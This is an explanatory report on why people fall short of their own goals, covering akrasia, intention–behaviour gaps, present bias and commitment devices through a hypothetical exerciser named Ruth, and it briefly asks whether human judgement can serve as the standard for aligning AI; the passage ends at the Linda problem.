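# Goal distortion and cognitive bias: why people fall short of their own goals, and whether human judgement can be the standard for AI

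## What it means to fall short of one's own goals

People often fail to do things they sincerely want to do and are able to do. They resolve to save money but spend it, or swear off cigarettes and smoke one the same week. The main obstacle in such cases is the person's own conduct or judgement. Philosophers have studied the problem since antiquity, mostly under the name of weakness of will, or *akrasia*, which means intentionally doing one thing while judging that another would be better. Psychologists measure how often people carry out what they intend. Economists ask whether what people buy, save and sign up for is good evidence of what serves them.

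All this work relies on a modest standard of good conduct, which philosophers call instrumental rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person meets this standard insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. The standard does not cover whether those ends are worth having. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for this person to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing.

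Ruth, a hypothetical but ordinary woman of fifty, wants to be healthy in later life. She plans to exercise three times a week and buys a step counter to show how far she walks each day. She can fall short of her goal in several quite different ways.

### Stated, revealed and correct goals

Ruth says she wants to stay healthy. This is her *stated goal*, an aim a person sincerely says she has. A researcher who only watched her for a month, and saw her stay at home for nine of her twelve planned exercise sessions, might infer that she prefers an evening on the sofa to exercise. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a *revealed preference*. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) explains that both methods have weaknesses. People asked about a hypothetical choice often say one thing and later do another, a problem that observing real choices avoids. But surveys can measure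 some preferences that are hard to measure by observation.

Stated preferences can also mislead. They tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable responses, according to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), and *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) adds that the phrasing of a question can shift the answer.

People's behaviour can change for reasons that have little to do with what they want, so watching what they do instead of listening to what they say can also mislead us about their goals. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes four American companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. Six months after joining the company, 25% to 43% of employees were in the plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when they were enrolled unless they opted out. Many of these workers had probably never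 made a choice about the plan, since the change of default is unlikely to have altered how much they cared about their old age.

The same paper reports a case much like Ruth's. At one company, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said that they were saving too little. A third of this group planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Their behaviour suggested that they were content with their savings rate, which contradicted their answers. Beshears and colleagues hold that such people's true preferences are unclear, that economists should hesitate to take the behaviour at face value, and that self-reports deserve "some standing" as evidence.

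Treating a person's words and choices as evidence supposes that there is something further to find out. Beshears and colleagues call it her *normative preferences*, the ones that represent her actual interests. From here on, this report uses the broader term *correct goal* for the goal against which one ought to measure a person's conduct. Philosophers dispute what makes a goal correct. Some look to what the person desires, others to what is worth having whether she desires it or not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality, a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. He ought to press it if only his desires count, but presumably ought not to if the value of the end counts.

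Ruth's case is easier because her stated goal, health in later life, is acceptable on most accounts. It can therefore serve for now as her correct goal too.

### Four points of failure

A person can go wrong at several points between having an aim and acting on it. Tappolet's encyclopedia entry *Weakness of Will* describes the points that the philosopher Amélie Rorty identified in 1980. Someone reasoning about what to do may adopt a principle that conflicts with her own general ends, misread her situation, fail to draw the conclusion that follows, or draw it and not act on it. Only the last is akrasia in the strict sense. Rorty's account covers a single piece of reasoning, but Ruth's goal has to last for decades, so it can also fail in slower ways.

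**She plans well but does not act.** On Tuesday evening, Ruth has the time, her shoes are by the door, and she thinks she ought to go, but she watches television instead. This can happen without an irresistible urge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) quotes the philosopher J. L. Austin's remark that people often succumb to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

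Psychologists call the measured difference between what people intend and what they do the *intention–behaviour gap*, and for exercise it is large. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) pooled 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising, which means that intention statistically accounts for about 17% (0.41 squared) of the variation in exercise. In *From Intention to Enactment*, a 2026 study of Chinese undergraduates, more than a third of those who intended to exercise regularly did not report doing so at follow-up. These figures overstate the failure that concerns us, though. In *New developments in the intention-behavior gap for physical activity*, Englert, Rebar and colleagues (2023) list high stress, other priorities and waning motivation among the barriers to exercise. A student who skipped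 the gym because something else mattered more may have done what she thought best.

**She misjudges what would help.** Suppose instead that Ruth has no trouble getting off the sofa. Some years ago a neighbour who ran marathons died of a heart attack at fifty-eight. The memory is so vivid that Ruth now believes hard exercise is dangerous for people her age, and she limits herself to gentle strolls. She follows her plan, but it is a poor one. Her mistake reflects a *cognitive bias*, a systematic and predictable departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard of good reasoning. Random errors tend to cancel out across a large group, but some errors are systematic and do not. Beshears and colleagues cite surveys in which American workers, on average, rated their own employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund, although holding that stock ties their savings to a single company.

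*Goal distortion* occurs when a person starts pursuing a simpler or different goal in place of the original one. Suppose Ruth sets herself a target of 10,000 steps a day as a sign that she is active enough to stay healthy. By spring she has given up swimming because her wristband does not count it, and late one evening she paces the kitchen on a sore knee to make up the last six hundred steps. If asked, she would still say that she does it for her health, but her goal is now the step count.

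Enthusiasm for a number does not prove that a person's goal has been distorted. An older profile in IEEE Spectrum describes a man named Neilson who talked his wife, his parents and a coworker into buying step counters. They began to compete and, he said, found ways to "steal steps from each other". Within a year he was averaging about 13,000 steps a day and had lost 23 kilograms. The contest may have been very good for his health. One would have to see what he did on a day when more steps would have harmed him to know whether the count had become the goal.

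**Over the years she stops caring.** At fifty-five Ruth exercises twice a week, and at sixty she takes an occasional walk. The friends she trained with move away, she gets used to being out of breath on the stairs, and by sixty-seven the subject bores her. She never decided on any of this. She would have been dismayed if someone had described it to her at fifty, and she would not endorse it if she looked back over it all now. *Goal drift* is a gradual change in a person's goals that they neither decided on nor would endorse.

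Drift can look like the older notion of accidie, which Tenenbaum describes in *Akrasia and Irrationality* as the state of someone who recognises that he can and ought to bring about something valuable, yet does nothing about it. A person in that state still sees the point of the goal, but Ruth at sixty-seven no longer does. She feels no conflict between what she values and how she lives, which makes drift harder for her to notice.

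### Cases that resemble failure

People also miss their goals, or appear to, for reasons that are not defects of will or judgement.

The simplest reason people fall short of their goals is bad luck. Ruth breaks her leg on Tuesday morning and misses that day's training session, though her plan was sound and she would have carried it out. Bad luck can also affect her results, since she might train faithfully for twenty years and still develop an inherited disease.

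Ignorance is harder to distinguish from bias, since both involve a false belief. The philosophers' stock example of ignorance is a person who wants a gin and tonic but mixes the tonic with petrol, believing that the bottle holds gin. Ruth would be in a similar position if her wristband had a fault that added a third to every day's total, making her think she walked more than she did. She would walk further once someone told her about the fault. But if someone told her how rarely people die while exercising, she might agree, remember the neighbour and go on strolling. A bias tends to persist even after a person receives the information that ought to correct it. This seems to have happened with employer stock. Beshears and colleagues note that when Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt and their employees' retirement accounts suffered, workers at other American companies hardly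 reduced their holdings of their own employer's shares. The news was public, so lack of information is not a very good explanation, although some workers may have missed it or thought their own company was different.

Some people who seem to fall short of a goal never really held it. Ruth's brother tells his doctor that he means to get fit because he thinks patients are expected to say so, but he has made no plan and feels no regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on weakness of will acknowledges that people pay lip service to standards they do not accept, but doubts that this explains every apparent case of weakness. Smoking gives some support to that doubt. In US government survey figures cited by Beshears and colleagues, 70% of smokers said that they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day during the previous year in an attempt that failed. Going a day without cigarettes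 is unpleasant, and people seldom do something unpleasant for a goal they are only pretending to have.

A person may also have two real goals that conflict. On Thursday Ruth skips her session to sit with her sister in hospital, which she thinks is the better use of the evening. Her choice goes against her health goal but follows her judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Jimmy, who picks chocolate mousse over a bowl of dry cereal. He knows the cereal is healthier, but he cares about more than health at dinner, and all things considered he thinks the mousse is the better dessert. An observer who assumed health was his only goal would mistake his choice for weakness of will.

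Finally, people change their minds, and they may have good reason to. Suppose that at sixty-eight Ruth talks to her doctor, thinks it over for some weeks, and decides to give her remaining energy to writing a history of her town, accepting that she will be frailer for it. Her exercise log might look just like that of the Ruth who drifted, but this Ruth made a decision knowing the consequences and still endorses it a year later. The distinction is not always so clear. If Ruth decides on a rainy day that exercise is overrated, and thinks otherwise a few hours later, she did change her mind, but without much thought.

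The attendance record from Ruth's gym is not enough to tell these cases apart, because the sofa, the broken leg and the hospital visit all appear as the same absence. Economists have the same difficulty with household saving. A household that saves little may care little about the future and forecast its medical bills correctly, or it may care a great deal and underestimate the bills. Beshears and colleagues concede that it is hard to know which. To distinguish failure from cases that only look like it, one has to know what the person believed at the time, what she judged best, and whether she would stand by that judgement afterwards.

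### Why this matters for AI

*AI alignment* is the work of making AI systems reliably serve the goals they ought to serve. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides it into the technical question of how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and the normative question of which values or principles those should be. The candidates Gabriel compares include a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and moral values. In practice, developers train AI systems on human choices and rely on human judges to check the results. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that alignment efforts lean heavily on human preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want,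 and that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it. For this reason, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes treating preferences as *proxies*, or measurable stand-ins, for people's values rather than as the target itself. Ruth's case shows how human judgement can be a poor standard both when people supply the examples and when they grade the results. A system that learned from her evenings might offer her more television, and one that learned from her wristband might send her out on a sore knee. If she graded its advice about exercise, she might well mark down the good advice because she remembers her neighbour.

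## Knowing what is better and not doing it

Most people would explain Ruth's Tuesday evening in front of the television as weakness of will. Philosophers have found this idea harder to accept, because people mostly do what they think best. If someone can judge one course best, be free to take it, and calmly do something else, it is unclear what that judgement amounts to.

### Can a person act against her own judgement?

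According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Socrates denies in Plato's *Protagoras* that anyone who knows or even believes that a better course is open will carry on with a worse one. Apparent weakness must then be a kind of ignorance. The dialogue compares it to an error of eyesight, in which near pleasures seem bigger than distant ones, just as near objects do. On this account Ruth has misjudged, at seven in the evening, how much an evening's comfort is worth against her health at seventy. A stronger will would not help her, because she needs a better way of measuring the two.

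But if someone had asked Ruth during the advertisements, she would have said that going to the gym was the better choice. R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century moral philosopher, argued that she could not fully mean it. He reasoned that a judgement about what one ought to do is meant to guide conduct, and can do so only if it answers the question "What shall I do?" The answer is an instruction to oneself, and anyone who sincerely accepts an instruction to act now, and can act, does so. On this view, if Ruth stayed on the sofa, either she was psychologically unable to get up or she was using "ought" merely to report what other people would say. Neither describes her well, because she would have got up at once to answer the door, and the next morning she is annoyed at having failed by her own standards, whatever her doctor thinks. Hare accepted this odd conclusion because, if judging an action best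 had no special tie to doing it, Ruth's staying on the sofa would be no more puzzling than someone noticing the roundest stone on a beach and leaving it there.

Aristotle tried to keep part of Socrates' view without denying that people seem to act against their better judgement. In the seventh book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he points out that people can have knowledge without using it, as they do when asleep or drunk. Someone overcome by an appetite may be in a similar state. He can recite the right conclusion, as a drunk man can recite poetry, without being guided by it. Ruth knows that exercise protects her health and that tonight's session is exercise, but with the television on she doesn't connect the two. Aristotle also distinguishes people who deliberate and then fail to keep to the result from impetuous people who never deliberate. His account fits Ruth well if she becomes absorbed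 in a film and remembers the gym at ten o'clock, but less well if she sits there all evening thinking clearly that she should be on the treadmill.

Most recent discussion starts from a paper that Donald Davidson published in 1970. Davidson was certain that weak-willed actions happen and wanted to explain why they seem impossible. He defined them by three conditions: a person does something intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. The air of impossibility comes from two principles that sound like common sense:

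- **P1.** Whoever wants one action more than another, and thinks both are open to her, will do the one she wants more if she intentionally does either.
- **P2.** Whoever judges one action better than another wants it more.

Ruth judges the gym better than the sofa, so by P2 she wants to go more than she wants to stay. She also believes she is free to do either, so by P1 she will go if she intentionally does either, but she intentionally stays.

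Davidson avoided the contradiction by distinguishing a conditional judgement, that going is better in the light of certain considerations, from an unconditional one, that going is better. A detective can think that all the evidence he has seen points to the colonel without yet concluding that the colonel did it. In the same way, Ruth can think that everything she knows favours the gym without concluding that going is better. An "all things considered" judgement is still conditional, even when it covers every consideration she has, and P1 and P2 together rule out only acting against an unconditional judgement. As Li (2014) explains in *Davidson on Actions*, she instead draws her unconditional conclusion from a rival consideration, for instance that she is tired and the film is good. She does not contradict herself, but she does break what Davidson called the principle of continence, which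 tells people to do what they judge best on all the available reasons. Comfort is a reason for staying in, but in her own view she has no adequate reason for staying in *rather than going*.

Many philosophers doubt that this is enough. Michael Bratman described a depressed man named Sam who, well into a bottle of wine on the night before an early start, tells a friend that he thinks it would be best to stop but is drinking anyway. Ruth could say the same about the gym. Davidson would have to reply that she has not really drawn the conclusion she has just stated, and the only sign of this is that she has not acted on it. That is close to Hare's position. Alfred Mele rejected the tight link between judging and wanting. He argued that the strength of a desire can be out of line with how highly a person rates its object, and that a reward close at hand can motivate her more than she thinks it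 should. This fits Ruth much better. But a desire that moves her regardless of what she thinks begins to look like a compulsion, and Mele then has to explain in what sense she chose the sofa.

### Broken resolutions and bad judgements

In a 1999 essay, Richard Holton argued that the whole debate had picked out the wrong failure, because people ordinarily use "weakness of will" to mean giving up a *resolution* they should have kept. A resolution is an intention that a person forms to overcome feelings she expects to have later. Suppose that on Sunday Ruth resolves to exercise on Tuesday, even though she knows she will be tired then. If she stays at home because she is tired, Holton would call her weak-willed, whatever she now thinks best. He would not if she had broken her leg, because dropping the plan would then be reasonable.

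The two accounts differ on some of Ruth's evenings. If she made no plan, sees at seven o'clock that going to the gym would be best, and doesn't go, she acts against her judgement but breaks no resolution. Suppose instead that she resolved on Sunday to go, but on Tuesday persuades herself that a rest will do her more good and stays home. She has broken her resolution, but she is not akratic by Davidson's definition because she is doing what she now judges best. Yao points out in *Strong-willed Akrasia* that someone might also show strength of will in acting against her best judgement. Ruth would do so if she dragged herself to the gym with a fever while thinking she ought to be in bed.

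Holton's claim about ordinary usage has not held up well. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Holton and May ran experiments on how people apply the phrase and concluded that it covers a loose cluster of cases with no single defining feature. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* defends the older view on different grounds, arguing that people make resolutions to cope with akrasia, so breaking one is a secondary failure. Still, Holton was right to distinguish two failures, whichever deserves the name. Below, "weakness of will" has its traditional sense of acting against one's present judgement, and "broken resolution" refers to Holton's failure.

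Alison McIntyre argues that Ruth does worse to change her mind on the sofa than to sit there in conflict with herself, even though changing her mind spares her from acting against her judgement. Both Ruths have failed to manage themselves, but the one who admits that she should be at the gym still sees her reasons clearly, while the other has adjusted her opinion to suit her conduct. The difference also affects survey evidence, because if the Ruth who changed her mind were asked on Tuesday night whether she had done what she thought best, her answer would be recorded as a success.

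A person's judgement is also not always a safe guide to what would serve her. Nomy Arpaly gives the example of Emily, who has long believed that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. She is restless and sad, and her talents lie elsewhere, but she discounts all of this whenever she reconsiders. If she quits on impulse, she goes against her judgement, but Arpaly holds that she acts rationally because the reasons she had been ignoring favour quitting. Ruth might similarly skip the gym because of a heaviness in her limbs that she puts down to laziness but that is actually the start of pneumonia. Defenders of the traditional view answer that Emily's reasoning is still faulty, since she ignores her own conclusion about what she has most reason to do. That seems true of Emily, but it does not refute Arpaly's main point that someone can act against her own judgement and, on the same occasion,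 serve her correct goal.

### How large the gap is

Psychologists usually ask people what they intend to do, rather than what they judge best, and later record what they did. Their figures are therefore closer to measuring the failure Holton describes than the one Davidson describes. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reviews this work and reports an average correlation of 0.42 between intention and later behaviour across 465 studies. Some of that correlation arises because people who already exercise, for example, tend to intend to exercise and would probably have continued anyway. In the 239 studies that controlled for past behaviour, the partial correlation was 0.22.

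Webb and Sheeran, in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), tested whether intending to do something makes a person do it, which correlations cannot show. They collected 47 experiments in which researchers had randomly assigned some people to a treatment that succeeded in strengthening their intentions. On average, treatment raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (*d*) relative to the untreated group, and behaviour by 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the untreated group on intention, but only about 64% on behaviour.

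Even this probably overstates the effect of intention. Conner and Norman note that Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments whose treatments barely affected intentions (d = 0.07), and behaviour still changed by 0.20. Treatments evidently work partly in other ways, such as by raising people's confidence that they can change their behaviour, so we cannot credit all of the 0.36 to stronger intentions. The effect is weaker for exercise alone. In 11 experiments that Rhodes and Dickau pooled in 2012, intention rose by 0.45 but physical activity by only 0.15. A 2016 review by McDermott and colleagues, covering 25 experiments on exercise or diet, found larger increases of 0.64 in intention and 0.41 in behaviour.

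A simpler method is to count people. Rhodes and de Bruijn, in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (2013), pooled ten studies with 3,899 participants and sorted them into four groups:

| | Exercised enough | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to | 42% | 36% |
| Did not intend to | 2% | 21% |

Of all participants, 78% intended to exercise and 36% intended to but did not, so 46% of those who intended to exercise failed to do so. Ten years later, data from 25 samples and 29,600 people put this figure at 47.6%. People who intend to exercise therefore do so only about half the time, while hardly anyone exercises without intending to. We would expect this pattern if effort is the obstacle, but illness and overtime also prevent far more exercise than they cause.

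In the most recent large meta-analysis of exercise, Yang and colleagues found an average correlation between intention and behaviour close to Conner and Norman's, but the results varied widely. The correlation was 0.31 for people over sixty and 0.42 for those between twenty and sixty, so Ruth's intentions may predict her behaviour less well as she ages. It was 0.18 for people on low incomes and 0.46 for those on middle incomes. The low-income figure comes from only two samples, but if it holds up, it is a reason not to treat the gap between intention and behaviour as a measure of character, because people with little money may have less free time and nowhere pleasant to run.

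How well intentions predict behaviour also depends on how researchers measure the behaviour. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) cites a review in which intention and people's sense of control over the behaviour together explained 26% of the variation in exercise when participants reported it themselves, but only 12% when researchers used objective measures. People who say they intend to exercise may be inclined to say later that they did.

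Much of the gap between intention and action has causes other than weakness of will. Some people simply forget. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, describe an experiment in which 8% of healthy young adults forgot to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when something divided their attention. Others miss a brief opportunity or fail to make the necessary preparations. Many people no longer have the intention when the time comes. Across seven studies of physical activity that Conner and Norman cite, intention and behaviour correlated at 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and at 0.27 among the rest.

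*Beyond the cross-section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) makes this last point most strongly. In one study it cites, 71% of the variation in daily intentions to be active was within the same person from day to day. A correlation across thousands of people shows that those with stronger intentions tend to exercise more, but not that Ruth exercises more in the weeks when her own intention is stronger. The paper suggests asking people every day from Monday to Friday whether they intend to go to Friday's class, and then recording whether they went. That would show whether Ruth still intended to go as of Friday morning or had dropped the idea on Wednesday. Until more studies do this, nobody can say how much of the 46% or 48% consists of people acting against what they judge best.

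### Present bias

Ruth's plans fail in a regular way. On Sunday the session looks worthwhile, on Tuesday evening it does not, and by the next Sunday it looks worthwhile again. Economists explain this pattern by *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now, so that plans reverse when their time comes. The standard formula is:

U = u(now) + β · Σ δᵏ · u(k periods later)

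U is the value a person places on a course of action at the moment of choosing. The term u(now) is the pleasure or pain she gets immediately, and the sum adds up what she will get in each later period. The factor δ (delta) represents ordinary impatience, which shrinks each later benefit or cost a little more for every further period of delay. The factor β (beta) shrinks everything that is not immediate by the same proportion, whether it is a day away or a year. There is no present bias when β is 1, and the bias grows as β falls.

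Suppose that an exercise session on Tuesday takes Ruth 10 units of effort and brings a benefit worth 15 units a day later, with β = 0.6 and δ = 1. On Monday both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so β shrinks both, and the session is worth 0.6 × (−10 + 15) = +3. She plans to go. On Tuesday the effort is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit is still a day off. The session is now worth −10 + 0.6 × 15 = −1, so she stays at home, even though she has learned nothing new since Monday.

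Ordinary impatience does not make people break their plans in this way. If β were 1 and δ were 0.6, Ruth would be very impatient, but the session would be worth −0.6 to her on Monday and −1 on Tuesday, so she would never make the plan in the first place.

The formula clearly resembles Socrates' comparison with eyesight, but it does not settle the dispute between Socrates and his critics, because it describes what Ruth chooses and not what she believes while choosing. If on Tuesday she sincerely thinks the session is not worth the effort, her judgement has changed along with her choice, and she has broken a resolution without being akratic. If she still thinks she should go, the −1 measures how much she wants to stay on the sofa, and she is akratic, or weak-willed in the traditional sense.

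Economists call a person *sophisticated* if she foresees the reversal and *naive* if she does not. On Monday, a naive Ruth expects to go, because she believes that on Tuesday she will value going as someone with a β of 1 would, at −10 + 15 = +5. A sophisticated Ruth knows that Tuesday's figure will be −1, so she may give up planning or look for a way to commit herself in advance. Most people probably fall in between, knowing that they have a problem but underestimating it.

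*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) analysed three years of records for 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members who chose a monthly contract costing over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Over a whole membership, they could have saved about $600.

A sophisticated person, who foresees her own weakness, might willingly pay extra for a flat fee because each visit is then free, which makes going a little easier on the day. But members expected to visit 9.5 times a month and went 4.17 times, and such people should not be wrong about themselves by a factor of two. On average, 2.31 full months also passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, though cancelling took only a note or a word at the desk. DellaVigna and Malmendier conclude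 that the simplest explanation is overconfidence about either future self-control or future efficiency. They concede that pressure from the clubs' sales staff could explain most of the findings, but it would not easily explain the mistaken forecasts.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, measured naivety in an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They asked members to forecast their attendance over the next four weeks at various rates of pay per visit, then paid some of them at those rates and counted their visits. On average, the members behaved as though their β was 0.55 but expected to behave as though it was 0.84, so they anticipated only about a third of their present bias.

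### How strong present bias is

Estimates from a single gym may not apply elsewhere. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies and found that β depends heavily on what people are choosing. For money, the average β was 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after a correction for researchers' tendency to publish striking results. For other rewards, it was 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857).

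| β | Source of the value | Worth of the session the day before | Worth on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No present bias | +5.00 | +5.00 |
| 0.938 | Money, Cheung and colleagues | +4.69 | +4.07 |
| 0.750 | Other rewards, Cheung and colleagues | +3.75 | +1.25 |
| 0.600 | The example above | +3.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.550 | Gym visits, Carrera and colleagues | +2.75 | −1.75 |

Ruth would go to the gym if her β were the average for non-monetary rewards. When the benefit is 15, a β of 0.75 overturns only plans that take between 11.25 and 15 units of effort. With a β of 0.938, the range shrinks to between about 14.1 and 15, so present bias would hardly ever change what people did. Experiments with money give little support to the popular view that people are constantly in conflict with their future selves.

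Money may be a poor test, however, because the formula concerns when someone experiences a pleasure or an effort, and the date of a cash payment doesn't reliably show that. Someone who receives $20 today may enjoy it later, and someone who has to wait for it can usually spend other money in the meantime. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) analysed 220 estimates, all from one experimental method. They also found that the type of reward was the main source of disagreement between studies, though it mattered less after they corrected for selective reporting.

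An earlier paper, *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2020), found strong present bias for money as well as food in an experiment with 697 low-income Chinese high school students. The students' choices about money predicted their behaviour outside the experiment better than their choices about food did. One possible reason is that teenagers with little money and little chance to borrow spend cash as soon as they get it, which would make cash a fair test of their present bias.

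Effort is the category most relevant to exercise. In the 2025 meta-analysis, present bias was stronger for effort than for money, but weaker than for real consumption. This is hard to reconcile with the gym estimate of 0.55. Laboratory tasks may be less unpleasant than going to the gym, or the gym estimate may include other causes of absence. In either case, present bias seems to cause some broken plans but is unlikely to explain most of them.

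### What narrows the gap

Many intentions fail because people forget them, miss the chance to act or have second thoughts. The simplest remedy is to settle the details in advance. An *if-then plan*, also called an implementation intention, links an action to a specific cue. Instead of "I will exercise more", Ruth tells herself, "If it is Tuesday and I have hung up my work coat, then I will put on my running shoes." Hanging up the coat now reminds her of the plan, and she has less to decide when she is most likely to decide badly. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of d = 0.65 on whether people reached their goals, which is sizeable for a one-sentence plan. Exercise is again harder to change. Bélanger-Gravel, Godin and Amireault (2013) pooled trials on physical activity alone and found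 an effect of 0.31 just after the intervention and 0.24 at follow-up.

Planning alone is probably not enough. Yang and colleagues compared it with *action control*, which means keeping the goal in mind, checking one's progress and making an effort. With both in one statistical model, action control predicted exercise directly and planning no longer did. Planning seemed to help mainly by making action control easier, though the data are correlations and cannot prove this order of events. Habit also seems to matter. In *From Intention to Enactment*, Chinese students who followed through on their intentions planned more than those who did not, and their exercise was also more automatic. Someone with a habit needs less willpower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who seem best at resisting temptation may have arranged their lives so that they seldom meet it.

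A *commitment device* is a stronger measure, with which a person restricts her own later options or adds a penalty for failure. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested one with a bank in the Philippines in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). They offered 710 current or former customers a savings account that locked up their money until they reached a date or balance they had chosen, and 28% opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account, including those who declined it, than in the control group.

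The contracts that Carrera and colleagues offered at the gym also led people to exercise more. Members could choose between receiving $80 whatever they did and receiving it only if they made at least 8, 12 or 16 visits in four weeks. The conditional payment could never leave them with more money, but 64% chose it for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16. Members randomly assigned to the 12-visit condition made an average of 3.51 more visits over the four weeks.

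### Does paying to bind oneself show which goal is one's own?

Suppose that on Monday Ruth signs a contract to pay a fine if she skips Tuesday's session. In the worked example, going on Tuesday is worth −1 to her, so a fine of 2 units payable on the spot is enough to send her to the gym, and she never has to pay it. Someone without present bias would have no use for such a contract. Signing it may seem to show which goal is really Ruth's, because it exposes her to a fine, which talking about a goal or making a resolution does not. The contract therefore looks like unusually good evidence for anyone who wants to learn a person's goals from her conduct, including the designers of algorithms meant to infer them.

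The gym experiment gives reason for caution. Carrera and colleagues also offered members the opposite contracts, which paid the $80 only to those who went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. People aren't known to struggle with going to the gym too often, yet between 27% and 34% of members accepted. About half of those who committed themselves to more visits also committed themselves to fewer, though a person can hardly have both as real goals. The pattern held up when Carrera and colleagues checked whether members had confused the two offers or stopped paying attention. They think it more likely that many people misjudge what an unfamiliar contract is worth to them, or tend to accept novel options. Only eight of the 33 studies of commitment contracts they surveyed discussed explanations like these in any depth.

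Greater awareness of their own present bias did not make people more likely to choose the contracts either. Some members received information about their own past attendance and learned that people at this gym tended to overestimate how often they would go. This made them more aware of their present bias, but fewer of them then chose the contracts for more visits, perhaps because they realised they might lose the $80. The members with the most present bias were also not clearly the ones who signed. Results from the savings trial in the Philippines were similarly mixed. Women who showed present bias in questions about money were more likely to open the locked account, but there was no significant link for men, or for women when the questions were about rice or ice cream.

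A commitment device can leave a partially naive person worse off. Suppose Ruth believes her β is 0.65 when it is 0.6. She expects Tuesday's session to feel worth −0.25, so she signs up for a fine of 0.5, which she expects to be enough. On Tuesday the session feels worth −1, so she skips it and pays the fine. Something similar seems to have happened in the gym study. The researchers estimate that people who took the 12-visit contract lost the equivalent of $18.69 each, even when judged by their own long-run preferences. Offering everyone a plain subsidy for each visit produced the same increase in exercise more efficiently.

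Carrera and colleagues nonetheless detected a real wish to exercise more beneath the noise, by asking members how much they would give up for a payment per visit. If a member expects to make eight visits and cares only about the money, an extra dollar per visit is worth $8 to her. If she would give up more than $8 for it, the excess is what she will pay to be pushed towards the gym in future. By this measure, members valued each additional future visit at $1.78 on average. Careful questions about price can therefore show that a group of people would like to behave differently, even though most commitment contracts are weak evidence about an individual.

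Even perfect evidence of this kind would show only what Ruth wants on Monday, and on Tuesday she might be just as willing to pay to get out of the session. In the worked example, she would pay up to 3 units on Monday to secure the session and up to 1 on Tuesday to avoid it. The higher bid doesn't settle which goal is really hers, because a smaller benefit can reverse the order even when exercise is still worthwhile. If the benefit fell from 15 units to 11, it would still exceed the cost, but she would bid only 0.6 on Monday and 3.4 on Tuesday. Economists usually favour Monday's preference. Whether they are right depends on what makes a goal correct, which bids cannot establish. Holton mentions someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. Even if that person staked a month's wages on the resolution, it would still be sensible to drink.

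## Biases that misdirect the pursuit of a goal

Ruth could get up from the sofa every Tuesday and still fail if her beliefs about exercise were wrong. Present bias leads people to abandon a good plan when it is time to act. Other biases distort the beliefs behind the plan, so even someone with perfect self-control would follow a mistaken plan.

### What makes an error a bias

Since a cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of good reasoning, its errors lean one way. Statisticians separate this lean from mere scatter with a simple identity:

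average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the average error, and variance measures how widely the errors scatter around that average. Suppose the walk to the swimming pool takes 20 minutes. If Ruth guesses 14, 16, 14 and 16 minutes on four occasions, her average error is −5, the variance is 1 and the average squared error is 26. If she guesses 15, 25, 15 and 25, her average error is 0, and the average squared error of 25 comes entirely from variance. The two sets of guesses are about equally inaccurate, but only the first is biased, and relying on it would make her late every time.

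A claim of bias makes sense only relative to a standard. Some standards, such as how long a walk takes, can be measured with a stopwatch, but many claims of bias rest on others, such as a rule of probability or the person's own aims. If Ruth takes the long way through the park, she errs by the standard of speed, but perhaps she likes the trees. Someone can therefore accept all of an experiment's findings about people's behaviour and still deny that they show a bias, by rejecting the standard.

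### The Linda problem

A well-known experiment on bias tests people's judgement against a rule that is hard to reject, that two things cannot be more probable together than either is alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

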